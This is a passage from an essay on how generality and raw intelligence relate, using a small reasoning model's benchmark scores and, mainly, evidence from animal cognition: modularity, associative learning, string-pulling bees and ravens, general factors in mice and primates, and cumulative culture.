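A single scale can mislead, as one small reasoning model's results show. The model scored 61.8 percent on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 59.1 percent on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge, so neither test is simply harder than the other. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking all tasks along one line. The model also scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems that require reasoning far below the model's level, and 13.3 percent on harder olympiad problems.

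In the profiles, larger models were stronger mainly in knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, abstraction and understanding other minds. Developers can apparently raise some abilities more than others. This doesn't imply that they can raise generality without also raising raw intelligence, since larger size and step-by-step reasoning each improved several abilities and allowed the models to solve harder problems.

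A researcher could get a single generality score from a profile by measuring how even its eighteen levels are. That would only work if level 4 for logical reasoning were as demanding as level 4 for knowledge of natural science. The researcher would also have to decide whether to weight all the scales equally. Several scales measure knowledge, so a model that knows many facts but reasons poorly could look broader than one that reasons well but knows few facts.

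Zhou and colleagues offer a way to check a difficulty scale, which is to test whether it predicts the individual problems a model will solve. Their ratings did so even on new kinds of task, and did better than methods that learn directly from the text of the problems, which suggests that the ratings capture something real about what makes tasks hard for these models. But a stretched version of the scale with the same order could also predict success well, because a predictor can learn new cut-off points from the data. Successful prediction can therefore show that tasks are in roughly the right order without showing how far apart they should be. In the example with four agents, the order was the same every time, and the spacing alone determined whether generality and raw intelligence seemed to be related.

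## How evolution produced broad competence in animals of little intelligence

A wild mouse has to find food, avoid cats, remember the way home and attract a mate, and great skill at three of these can't make up for complete failure at the fourth. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, make a similar point about early humans, who had to manage a whole network of other tasks to reproduce.

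Suppose an animal must succeed at four tasks to leave offspring. If it has an independent 75 percent chance at each, it succeeds at all four about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). An animal that always succeeds at three of the tasks and always fails at the fourth has the same average success rate but leaves no offspring. Natural selection therefore favours adequate performance at every essential task over brilliance at a few. Failing at an inessential task, such as algebra for a mouse, doesn't reduce an animal's chance of leaving offspring.

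### The resource argument

Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 percent of its energy, according to *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that this energy demand favours breadth. If a species has enough energy to handle either two easy situations or one hard one, it is more likely to thrive by handling the two easy ones.

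For example, situations A and B might each take 3 units of neural tissue to handle, and C might take 6. If all three are equally common, an animal with 6 units succeeds two-thirds of the time if it can handle A and B, and one-third of the time if it can handle only C. The argument assumes that the situations are equally likely and equally rewarded. If C comes up more than half the time, the animal that can handle only C does better. The argument also adds successes together, so it doesn't apply when failing at C is fatal, as it is for an animal that can't catch or digest the only food available.

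In the earlier report on the same metric, Hernández-Orallo compares two ways of improving a species. Suppose it can already solve every task up to difficulty 10, and each further success takes effort equal to the task's difficulty. It could improve at every kind of task until it reached difficulty 11:

effort = ∫ h dh from 10 to 11 = 10.5, which adds 1 to raw intelligence

Or it could put the same effort into only a tenth of the kinds of task, and reach difficulty 17.6 in those:

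effort = ∫ 0.1h dh from 10 to 17.6 = 10.5, which adds 0.76 to raw intelligence

The specialist gains less because its extra successes are on harder tasks that take more resources, but its disadvantage is small. If its favoured tasks came up about 1.4 times as often as each of the other kinds, the two improvements would be equally useful, and at higher ratios specialising would be more useful. Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialising is better when some tasks are much more common than others, and expects general improvement to be better when the environment is unpredictable.

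The comparison also assumes that a task of a given difficulty takes an animal the same effort whether it uses specialised or general machinery. But specialised abilities may need much less extra brain tissue than general ones, according to a review by Burkart and colleagues that Hernández-Orallo cites. They also contribute more directly to survival, so it is puzzling that general ability evolved at all. One possible answer is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, that large brains protect animals against changes in their environment and that this benefit makes up for the extra tissue.

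Hernández-Orallo also simulated selection on 200 imaginary individuals with random results on 200 tasks. At first, generality and raw intelligence were uncorrelated (−0.01). Among individuals with at least half of the possible raw intelligence, the correlation was 0.08. Among those that succeeded with little wasted effort, it was 0.39, and among those that met both conditions, 0.62. Pressure to save energy could therefore link two initially unrelated properties. But part of the link comes from the definitions, because at any level of raw intelligence, succeeding on the easiest tasks takes the least effort, and that pattern also scores higher on the formula for generality.

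### Specialists and generalists

Ecologists call a species a generalist if it thrives in a wide variety of conditions and a specialist if it thrives only in a narrow range. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely does not hold for specialists. A koala eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, so it faces the same problem at almost every meal. An improvement that helps only with eucalyptus can therefore benefit it more than one that helps a little with every plant.

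Ecological specialisation is weak evidence about generality in either direction. The koala, like the bat with its sonar, is specialised in one respect but handles many other kinds of task, so it isn't narrow in the way a chess program is. A wide habitat doesn't prove that an animal has broad abilities either, because a species could spread across a continent with one simple rule, such as eating anything that fits in its mouth.

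### Breadth from many modules

A brain that handles many tasks could contain many separate mechanisms or a few widely useful ones. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) describes massive modularity as the view that the mind consists largely, or perhaps entirely, of innate modules, which are mental processes each specialised for one kind of problem.

Cosmides and Tooby, the best-known defenders of modules, argue that when two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will usually do better than one compromise. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the leopard call climbs a tree, while the eagle call makes it look up or dive into the bushes. A single call for "danger" would leave the listener to guess which escape to try.

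They also argue that a purely general learner couldn't tell when it had made a mistake, because what counts as a mistake differs from one part of life to another. Having sex with a sibling is usually an evolutionary mistake, while helping one often isn't. Even if the learner worked out that it should avoid siblings as mates, it couldn't tell whether to avoid them in everything else.

Some of the relevant facts are also invisible within one lifetime. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

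C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is how closely they are related, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose helping her brother would cost a girl 2 and benefit him 3. The rule tells her not to help, because 2 is more than 1.5. But her brother's genes do better if she helps, and so do her mother's, since her mother is equally related to both children. The people who teach her how to behave therefore have reason to teach her the wrong rule, and she will never see the long-term results that could correct it. Natural selection can still favour the right rule, because it works through the results of many lives over many generations.

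Finally, a learner with no built-in guidance faces too many possibilities. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that general mechanisms may exist, but only alongside specialised ones that guide them.

If breadth comes from modules, it can grow while raw intelligence stays the same. Vervets that evolved a fourth alarm call could cope with another predator without being able to solve harder problems. Such an animal would be like the bundle of a thousand small programs, except that its programs would have come from natural selection.

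### Breadth from general learning

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) accept that a completely blank mind couldn't have evolved, but they argue that evolution supplied goals and often left the means open. A hungry child can cry for a parent, repeat whatever worked last time, copy somebody who is eating or make a plan. Hunger gives the child a reason to act, and its disappearance shows that the action worked, so the child doesn't need a separate mechanism for each way of getting food.

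This is a good answer to the argument about mistakes. What counts as a mistake may differ between feeding and mating, but an animal could have different built-in goals for the two and still use the same learning process for both. An inherited affection for siblings could similarly produce much of the behavior that Hamilton's rule predicts, without specifying how to help them. Built-in goals are a weaker answer to the problem of too many possibilities, because an animal can tell from its hunger that a sequence of actions succeeded, but not which of a million sequences to try. In Chiappe and MacDonald's account, memory, imitation and planning narrow the choice.

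Their main example of a domain-general mechanism, one that serves many kinds of problem, is general intelligence. It depends heavily on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and they think many animals have simpler forms of it. Their second example is associative learning, which demands less of working memory. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, although bells had never signalled food to their ancestors. Animals can learn to connect many kinds of events if one reliably comes shortly before the other. This works because causes usually come shortly before their effects.

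The same animal can also have specialised forms of learning. A rat that feels sick after a meal associates the sickness with the food, even if it has noticed lights and sounds more recently. It can learn this over much longer delays than is typical of other learning, and it learns more readily when the food is unfamiliar. Rats have met unfamiliar foods for so long that they have evolved a specialised way of dealing with them. So a problem can be new to an individual even when its species has long faced problems of that type.

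Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can produce complex mechanisms only for conditions that recur over many generations, and that an animal's success with new problems is a side effect. But unpredictability can itself be a recurring condition. If each generation meets different surprises, selection can favour the ability to learn from them, even though no particular surprise returns.

Chiappe and MacDonald think this happened during the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which humans evolved. Pollen from Europe shows repeated shifts between wet forest and cold, dry grassland over the past million years, and some changes between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. Many mammals became more flexible in their diets and social groups over this period. The timing fits the argument but can't establish that the climate caused the added flexibility.

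If much of an animal's breadth comes from general learning, its breadth and raw intelligence are more likely to rise together. A better memory for what happened just before a reward would help an animal learn about food, predators and routes. It would also let the animal learn connections that were previously too hard for it.

### Breadth from combining tools

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that human brains contain an unusually large set of mental tools and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them. These combinations need not be specialised, even if the individual tools are.

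Hanson compares the brain to the metabolism of a single-celled organism. Such organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. This is wasteful, but many different sets of enzymes can then turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so random changes are more likely to produce something that works. In his similar example of an electronic circuit, four logic gates are enough to connect four inputs to four outputs in any way, but evolution by small random changes works much better with sixteen. Skeletons, by contrast, have no large stock of spare bones for new uses, and Hanson thinks this is why they adapt more slowly.

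Doubling an animal's tools from 10 to 20 raises the number of different two-tool sequences it could try from 90 to 380, and the number of three-tool sequences from 720 to 6,840. If some of the longer sequences solve harder problems, adding tools increases both range and raw intelligence. But the animal also has more sequences to search, which is the problem Cosmides and Tooby raised about general learners. Hanson's proposal partly avoids this problem because many combinations can do the same job, so the search doesn't have to find one particular answer.

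Hanson points to several features of human brains that fit the proposal. A task activates less of the brain after practice, and people can often recover abilities after brain damage, as if they had found another combination that worked. These observations also fit other theories, since a general learning process could become more efficient with practice too.

### What happens when an animal meets a new problem

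An animal that relies mainly on modules should do well when a new problem resembles one its ancestors faced and badly when the resemblance is misleading. An animal with strong general learning should start badly but improve with feedback, even on a task with no counterpart in nature. On Hanson's account, an animal should succeed if it already has all the skills it needs to combine, and fail if one is missing.

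Pigeons fit Hanson's prediction well. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to push a box and, separately, to peck at an object resembling a banana. The pigeons could then combine the two skills to solve a new problem. Pigeons that had learned only one skill could not solve it.

Ravens seem to need less training. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To reach it, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some ravens managed this soon after first seeing the problem, and they didn't pull strings attached to rocks. Heinrich concluded that they had worked out the solution in their heads. Chiappe and MacDonald note that each movement may be innate, in which case only the sequence was new.

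A single success on a new problem cannot refute the modular account, because Cosmides and Tooby allow for such successes as side effects. But they expect animals to perform really well only in conditions like those their ancestors faced, so strong performance across many unfamiliar tasks would count against the account more than one raven's success does.

### Bees and beetles

Insects are a harder test for general learning because their brains are so small. Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, gave bumblebees a task much like the ravens'. The bees first learned to feed from blue artificial flowers. The researchers then put the reward out of reach, so that a bee could get it only by pulling a string. A small minority solved the problem without help, and most of the others could learn the solution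 through training in small steps.

The researchers also let 52 bees watch from a transparent cage while a trained bee pulled strings, twice on each of five feeding trips. They then gave 25 of these observers five minutes to solve the task alone. Fifteen succeeded, compared with 2 of 25 untrained bees, according to a *Correction* to one of the charts (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016). If watching made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 5,000 such experiments.

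Bees are unlikely to have a module for pulling strings, so the results support general learning. But 23 of the 25 untrained bees failed, as expected if animals struggle with problems unlike those their ancestors faced. The bees that watched others could also have learned something simpler than how to pull a string. If bees tend to visit places where they have seen other bees feeding, watching would have brought them to the string, and they could have discovered the rest by trial and error. Alem and colleagues attribute the behaviour to simple associative mechanisms.

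A later study, *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024), describes three ways an animal could solve such problems. It might pull towards the nearest reward, keep pulling because it sees the reward approach, or understand that the string moves the reward. New Caledonian crows, known for making tools, may depend on seeing the reward approach. When researchers restricted that view, crows with no experience of string pulling failed a version of the task with a broken string. An animal can therefore succeed at string pulling without understanding how it works. The bumblebees' achievement may mostly reflect range, because they learned an unfamiliar kind of task, rather than raw intelligence.

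Some male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, which is the kind of failure the modular account predicts. A bottle resembles a female beetle enough to trigger mating behaviour, and the male has no mechanism for checking further.

Feedback could explain much of the difference between the beetles and the bees. A bee that pulls the right string gets sugar within moments, so it can learn from success. A beetle that mates with a bottle never finds out that it produced no offspring. Cosmides and Tooby raise the same problem about helping relatives, where the results are also invisible. This problem suggests that even a very good general learner would need built-in guidance for choosing a mate, and that experience may not correct that guidance when it goes wrong.

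A single insect can be flexible at one task and rigid at another. Honeybees learn to find their way around after a few short flights, as Barron and colleagues point out, but they communicate through an innate dance. Both abilities broaden the bee's competence, but only the learned one can adjust to a new landscape within the bee's lifetime.

### How learning abilities evolved

Barron and colleagues divide the evolution of animal minds into five major changes in how information moves through the nervous system. They don't grade the changes for generality or raw intelligence. The last two columns of this table apply those terms to the abilities they describe.

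| Nervous system | Examples | What it makes possible | Range | Raw intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish, sea anemones | Quick coordination of a larger body; very simple learning | Rises | Rises slightly |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | Combining the senses; learning from context | Rises | Rises |
| Recurrent | Insects | Connecting events separated in time; simple abstract relationships | Rises slightly | Rises |
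| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Long sequences of actions; predictions over different timescales | Rises | Rises |
| Reflective | Humans | Changing one's own way of tackling a task | Rises | Rises |

Learning is older than nervous systems. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, can learn to stop responding to a repeated stimulus. Nerve nets let larger animals coordinate their bodies faster than chemicals spreading from cell to cell could. A hydra, a tiny freshwater relative of jellyfish, has three separate networks of neurons. One narrows its body, another pulls it into a ball, and the third makes it stretch in response to light. Each network adds to what the animal can do, but none of these behaviors requires it to solve a difficult problem.

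A central brain combines information from different senses. This lets worms learn that a cue means different things in different contexts, or that two cues together mean something that neither means alone. These relationships are harder to learn than a single association, so a central brain increases raw intelligence. It also increases range, because the animal can use more kinds of information and control a body with more specialised parts.

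In an insect's brain, signals also travel back to earlier stages of processing. This feedback can keep activity going after a stimulus has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events that happen at different times. The main gain is in raw intelligence, because an insect that could already learn about smells can now learn harder relationships between them. The range of tasks it can do also grows, because some tasks, such as following a sequence, are impossible without this kind of memory.

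Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have several such loops working in parallel. In mammals, some loops help choose a goal while others refine the movements needed to reach it. Different tasks can also use the same stored information. This resembles the shared machinery that could make breadth and intelligence rise together. However, two tasks that need the same information at the same moment can interfere with each other, which limits how much the animal can do at once.

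According to Barron and colleagues, the human brain can also represent and change how it works. A person can learn a better method for a whole class of problems as well as the answer to one of them. Such methods can extend to new subjects and harder questions, especially once people can share them through language.

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change might have spread at first only because it saved resources. For example, connecting ten parts of a body directly to one another takes 45 links, while connecting each to a central hub takes only 10. Recurrent brains can use the same neurons repeatedly instead of growing extra layers. Descendants could later evolve abilities that the old design could not support. The table therefore describes what each kind of brain made possible, and the first animals to have it may have been no more broadly competent or intelligent than their parents.

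The order is also less certain than a table makes it look. Brains don't fossilise, so Barron and colleagues offer only possible explanations. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka divide the same history by kinds of learning, from the first learning with neurons through simple associations, open-ended associative learning and imagination to the use of symbols. Barron and colleagues object that lists of abilities tend to favour whatever people find impressive about themselves. They also deny that later designs are simply better. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a small animal with a short life may have little use for great flexibility.

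## Whether abilities rise together across animals, and what sets humans apart

If new kinds of nervous system usually increased both range and raw intelligence, the two should still be correlated in living animals. Researchers test many members of one species to see whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, and they compare species to see whether the same ones lead on most tasks. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the general factor within a species g and the one across species G.

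Comparing animals within a species and comparing species averages can give opposite results. Suppose three members of one species score 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1 on two tasks. Members of a second species score 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4, and members of a third score 7 and 9, 8 and 8, and 9 and 7. Within each species, animals that do better on one task do worse on the other. But the species averages are 2 and 2, 5 and 5, and 8 and 8, so the two abilities are perfectly correlated across species.

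### Mice that learn quickly

Most of the evidence within species comes from mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes a test of 56 mice on five kinds of learning: recognising which signal came before something unpleasant, avoiding a place where something unpleasant had happened, keeping track of a route, telling odours apart and navigating. The experimenters used a genetically varied strain because very similar animals would have shown few differences to correlate. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38 percent of the differences between the mice. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41 to 42 percent in two groups of 30 mice, and a study of 241 mice also found 38 percent.

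A timid or clumsy mouse might do badly at everything without being less intelligent. To check this, one group of researchers gave 43 mice the learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. According to Burkart and colleagues, fear and physical ability didn't explain the general factor. Mice that explored more scored higher, but a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning.

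The factor also predicted success on harder problems. Mice with high scores were better at finding an efficient way to search a complex maze, and at inferring what a new object meant by ruling out the ones they knew. The mice's general scores rose when experimenters trained their working memory. These results are the best evidence in any non-human animal that one improvement can help with several kinds of task and with harder tasks.

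The scores don't show that some mice can learn a wider range of things than others. They record how well each mouse learned, and a mouse with a low general score might still learn the same five things as the quicker mice, only more slowly.

### How strong the correlations are

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. A correlation of that size means that animals' scores on one task account for about 3 percent of the variation in their scores on another. Poirier and colleagues conclude that the support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

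This seems to contradict the mouse results, but most of the difference is in how researchers report the numbers. Animal studies usually use principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If n tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.185, the share is 35 percent, not far below the figures for mice. It would be 20 percent even with no correlation, because each task supplies a fifth of the variation. In people the share is typically about 40 percent, which requires an average correlation of 0.33 in a battery of ten tests but only 0.25 in a battery of five.

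The table applies this to some of the studies that Burkart and colleagues review.

| Animals | Tasks | Share of first component | Share if tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | 48% | 17% |
| 11 bowerbirds | 6 | 44% | 17% |
| 21 bowerbirds | 6 | 27.5% | 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | 34% | 17% |

The values in the last column are for a very large sample. In a small one, some tasks will correlate by chance, and the method picks out whichever combination looks strongest. With 11 birds and six unrelated tasks, the first component would commonly account for more than a third of the variation, so the 44 percent means much less than it seems to.

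Data from pheasants show that a first component can account for a sizeable share of the variation without being a general factor. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports six correlations among four abilities, which range from −0.17 to 0.24 and average about 0.03. The first component still accounts for 35 percent of the variation, but it isn't a general factor because it gives visual discrimination the opposite sign to the other three abilities.

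Recent studies disagree about whether abilities rise together across animals. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested wild magpies. The physical tasks shared a component that accounted for 41 percent of the variation, but no two of them correlated significantly, and the social task did not fit with the rest. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) also reports no significant correlations, and its first component accounted for only 20.4 percent of the variation. By contrast, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) found that pigeons' abilities do share a general structure. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a common factor in dogs, but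 treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

The true correlations may be stronger than the measured average, because animals' scores are noisy. If half of the variation in every score were luck, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Differences in practice can also hide a shared ability. If one chimpanzee grows up cracking nuts and another fishing for termites, each will be much better at its own skill even if they learn equally well. Burkart and colleagues recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and leaving out tasks such as tool use that depend heavily on experience. Laboratory mice have more uniform upbringings than wild magpies, which might explain part of the disagreement.

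### What the correlations could come from

Several researchers who commented on the review doubt that a correlation of any strength would reveal a general ability. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complex system usually make it worse. A harmful mutation that affects several abilities will therefore tend to lower all of them, and animals with more such mutations will do worse on all of them. If every mental ability has its own module, and each has a loading of 0.43 on the animal's general condition, any two abilities will correlate at 0.43² ≈ 0.185, the average for animals, even though they share no thinking process.

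Franck Ramus extends the argument by pointing out that each gene active in the brain usually influences several brain functions, and each brain function influences several abilities. Nutrition and disease also affect many abilities at once. He concludes that abilities would correlate positively even in an entirely modular mind, and probably in every animal with a nervous system.

Poor condition explains the mouse results less well than it would explain a simple correlation between abilities. A sickly mouse should run slowly and balance badly as well as learn slowly, but physical ability had little to do with the general factor. The gains from training working memory are also hard to attribute to mutations, since training doesn't change an animal's genes. Ruben Arslan and colleagues, who favour the mutation explanation, reply that similar studies in people haven't established that training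 improves abilities very different from the one trained. If it doesn't do so in mice, the case for one central process becomes much weaker.

The tasks may also be less varied than they look. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a general factor can appear when every task in a battery depends on the same mechanism, such as associative learning. That mechanism would be a real shared process, unlike general health, but it might not help with problems that need planning or reasoning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on associative learning in such tests, while people more often look for a rule. A g of similar size in mice and people could therefore have different causes.

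The abilities that people associate with intelligence don't always occur together either. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite work on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was independent of how often the birds innovated and how well and how quickly they solved problems.

### Comparing primate species

The correlations look much stronger when researchers compare species. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species using published reports rather than tests. The reports covered five kinds of behaviour: innovation, learning from others, using tools, getting at hidden or protected food, and deceiving other animals. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, three times the average within species.

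Counting reports is a good way to cover many species, but it inflates the counts for species that biologists watch more. If two species use tools equally often, and biologists watch one for 10,000 hours and the other for 500, the first will have about twenty times as many reports of tool use. It will probably have more reports of the other four behaviours too, so the five counts will correlate even if the abilities don't.

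Correcting for research effort removes some of this bias. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* discusses an earlier survey by Reader and Laland that used the same kind of data. Three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) accounted for 96 percent of the recorded cases of tool use. After the correction, their rates were still two to five standard deviations above the primate average, and tool use, innovation and social learning were still correlated.

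But the correction can't remove the bias that comes from what observers expect to see. Somebody who studies chimpanzees may look for tools and report a clever use of a stick, while somebody who studies lemurs may record only what they eat. A single event can also belong to several categories. A chimpanzee that finds a new way to get termites out of a mound with a twig is innovating, using a tool and extracting hidden food. Unless the researchers exclude such overlaps, they build a correlation into the data. A few species that are far ahead of the rest on everything can also produce a strong correlation, even if the abilities are unrelated among the others.

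Laboratory tests provide a check on the field reports because they have different biases. In 2006 Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, including tests in which the animals had to take a detour, pick the odd one out or wait before responding. A single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. It also correlated with the factor from the field reports and with a separate measure of self-control in 11 species. Observers' enthusiasm for chimpanzees is very unlikely to have produced all three results.

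Studies that give the same tasks to individuals from several species have been less favourable to G. *A Modular Mind?* found no general factor across 17 tasks in data from seven primate species, but the sample was only 99 animals, with as few as five in a species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual results are too noisy, and that great apes are too similar in general ability for small differences to show up. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are right, no result from a study this small could have counted much against G.

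Even if G is real, it only shows that the abilities evolved together. Across primates, species with long arms tend to have long legs, because large animals have larger limbs. But gibbons have arms much longer than their legs, and humans have the reverse. Body size usually changes both lengths, but natural selection can still change one without the other. A larger or faster brain might similarly raise many mental abilities in most lineages without preventing one of them from evolving alone.

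Related species also inherit much from common ancestors, so 62 species don't provide 62 independent tests. If the ancestor of the great apes became better at both social learning and tool use, all its descendants may have kept the improvement. One event would then appear in the data several times. (Reader, Hager and Laland did include analyses that take the family tree into account.)

Neither the field reports nor the experiments measure generality and raw intelligence separately. A species could have a high G because it does more kinds of things, because it solves harder problems, or because it does the same things more often. G is evidence against the view that evolution shapes each ability independently, but it doesn't show whether an animal with abilities as broad as a chimpanzee's could have evolved with much less raw intelligence.

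### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence. A fish may fail a test that a monkey passes because the fish sees the objects poorly, has no hands or isn't hungry enough to work for food. Macphail called these factors contextual variables. Anyone who wants to show that the fish is less intelligent has to rule them out, but someone else can always suggest another.

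If Macphail was right, generality and raw intelligence can't rise together among non-human vertebrates, because raw intelligence doesn't vary among them. A crow and a carp would differ in the range of tasks they can do only because they have different senses, bodies and instincts.

Factors other than ability can mislead researchers. In marmosets and their relatives, females have done better than males at solving problems. But females care more about food, and males spend more time watching for danger. When experimenters accounted for whether the animals were paying attention to the test, the males did just as well.

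Some tasks are less vulnerable to this problem. In reversal learning, an animal might first learn that a blue cup contains food and a yellow one doesn't. The experimenter then switches the contents and measures how long the animal takes to change its choice. Poor eyesight or low motivation may slow the first stage, but every animal has to pass that stage before the switch. In marmosets, how quickly they learned the original rule didn't predict how well they coped with the change. Reversal learning was also the task most closely related to Deaner's general factor.

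Complete equality between species is therefore hard to believe, since it would require differences in eyesight or appetite to raise some primates' scores and lower others' in nearly the same way in field reports, laboratory puzzles and tests of self-control. But the hypothesis still makes any particular ranking hard to trust. Burkart and colleagues call the problem an ongoing challenge for every comparison of species, and they note that the primate studies, unlike the mouse studies, hadn't controlled for motivation, anxiety or physical ability.

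### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Macphail made an exception for humans, but the best-known direct comparison suggests that exception is narrower than most people would expect. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten of its sixteen tasks tested physical skills, such as remembering where a reward was, following it as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The other six tested social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

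On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than either ape. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results didn't support the general intelligence explanation.

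The ages complicate this conclusion, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The battery therefore shows that humans become good at social tasks before they overtake chimpanzees at physical ones. Adult humans are obviously better than adult chimpanzees at physical problems, and the battery doesn't show otherwise.

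The testing conditions may also have put the apes at a disadvantage. A human experimenter gave the social cues, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret a member of another species. A chimpanzee that ignores a pointing finger may still understand what another chimpanzee wants. Confidence mattered too, since apes that were more willing to approach a stranger or a new object did better on the physical tasks. These objections weaken the social result more than the physical one, because the chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks despite any such disadvantage.

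Studies using the same battery have produced conflicting results about whether a single general factor underlies differences between individual chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues found two separate factors in the chimpanzees' scores, one for spatial tasks. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and reported a single general factor, with genetic differences accounting for about half of its variation. The results held up when most of those chimpanzees took the tests again two years later. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because a common way of making factors easier to interpret also tends to split a general factor into pieces. The battery may also be poor at detecting a single factor, since the children's scores didn't produce one in the original analysis either, although human tests normally do.

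The social result could mean that humans are more general than apes, or only that they are more intelligent. If reading a person's intention is no harder than following a hidden reward, the apes have a gap in their abilities that the children don't, and humans are more general. If it is much harder, the apes may be failing only because it is too hard for them. The battery doesn't put its social and physical tasks on a common scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived a scale for such a battery from the test results and found that generality and raw intelligence were only weakly correlated.

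### Whether culture makes humans more general

A stronger reason to think humans are more general is that they build on what earlier generations learned. Each generation can keep most of its parents' techniques and add some of its own, until people have techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Cubefox, who otherwise argued that humans are hardly more general than other animals, accepted that this might be an exception.

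Other animals have culture too. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (Hansen and Fuentes, 2026) reports wide agreement that many primates have some form of it, though most scholars still consider human culture distinctive. Animal culture usually doesn't accumulate, but *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (Claidière, Smith and colleagues, 2014) showed that baboons have some of what accumulation requires. A baboon had to reproduce a pattern on a touch screen, and its attempt, including any mistakes, became the pattern for the next baboon to copy. The patterns became more systematic as they passed along the chain, as they do in similar experiments with people. But the experimenters arranged the chain and supplied the task, and wild baboons don't build up techniques in this way.

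A simple calculation shows how accumulation could widen range without any increase in raw intelligence. Suppose a group invents 10 techniques in every generation and passes on a share s of everything it knows. The number of techniques it has will settle at

10 / (1 − s)

A group that passes on half of its techniques ends up with 20, one that passes on 90 percent ends up with 100, and one that passes on 99 percent ends up with 1,000. The members of all three groups are equally good at inventing things. A modest improvement in copying, or the arrival of language, could therefore quickly make a species look far more general.

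One reply is that this range belongs to the group, since nobody in a group with 1,000 techniques has to know them all. One person bakes, another sets bones and another builds boats, and each might be able to do little more than a member of a group with 20 techniques. A person who grew up alone would know almost none of the techniques. By this argument, culture makes humanity more general the way hiring more specialists makes a company more general.

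The reply is good if generality means present competence. It is much weaker if generality means what an individual can learn, because each person can learn almost any of the group's techniques. The child who became a baker could have become a boatbuilder instead, while a chimpanzee that grew up in the same town could have become neither.

Social learning can also widen the range of tasks an individual chimpanzee can do. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily treat a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. Growing up among tool users taught the first group an extra kind of task, and there is no reason to think it also gave them better brains. This is one of the few cases in animals where range seems to grow while raw intelligence stays the same.

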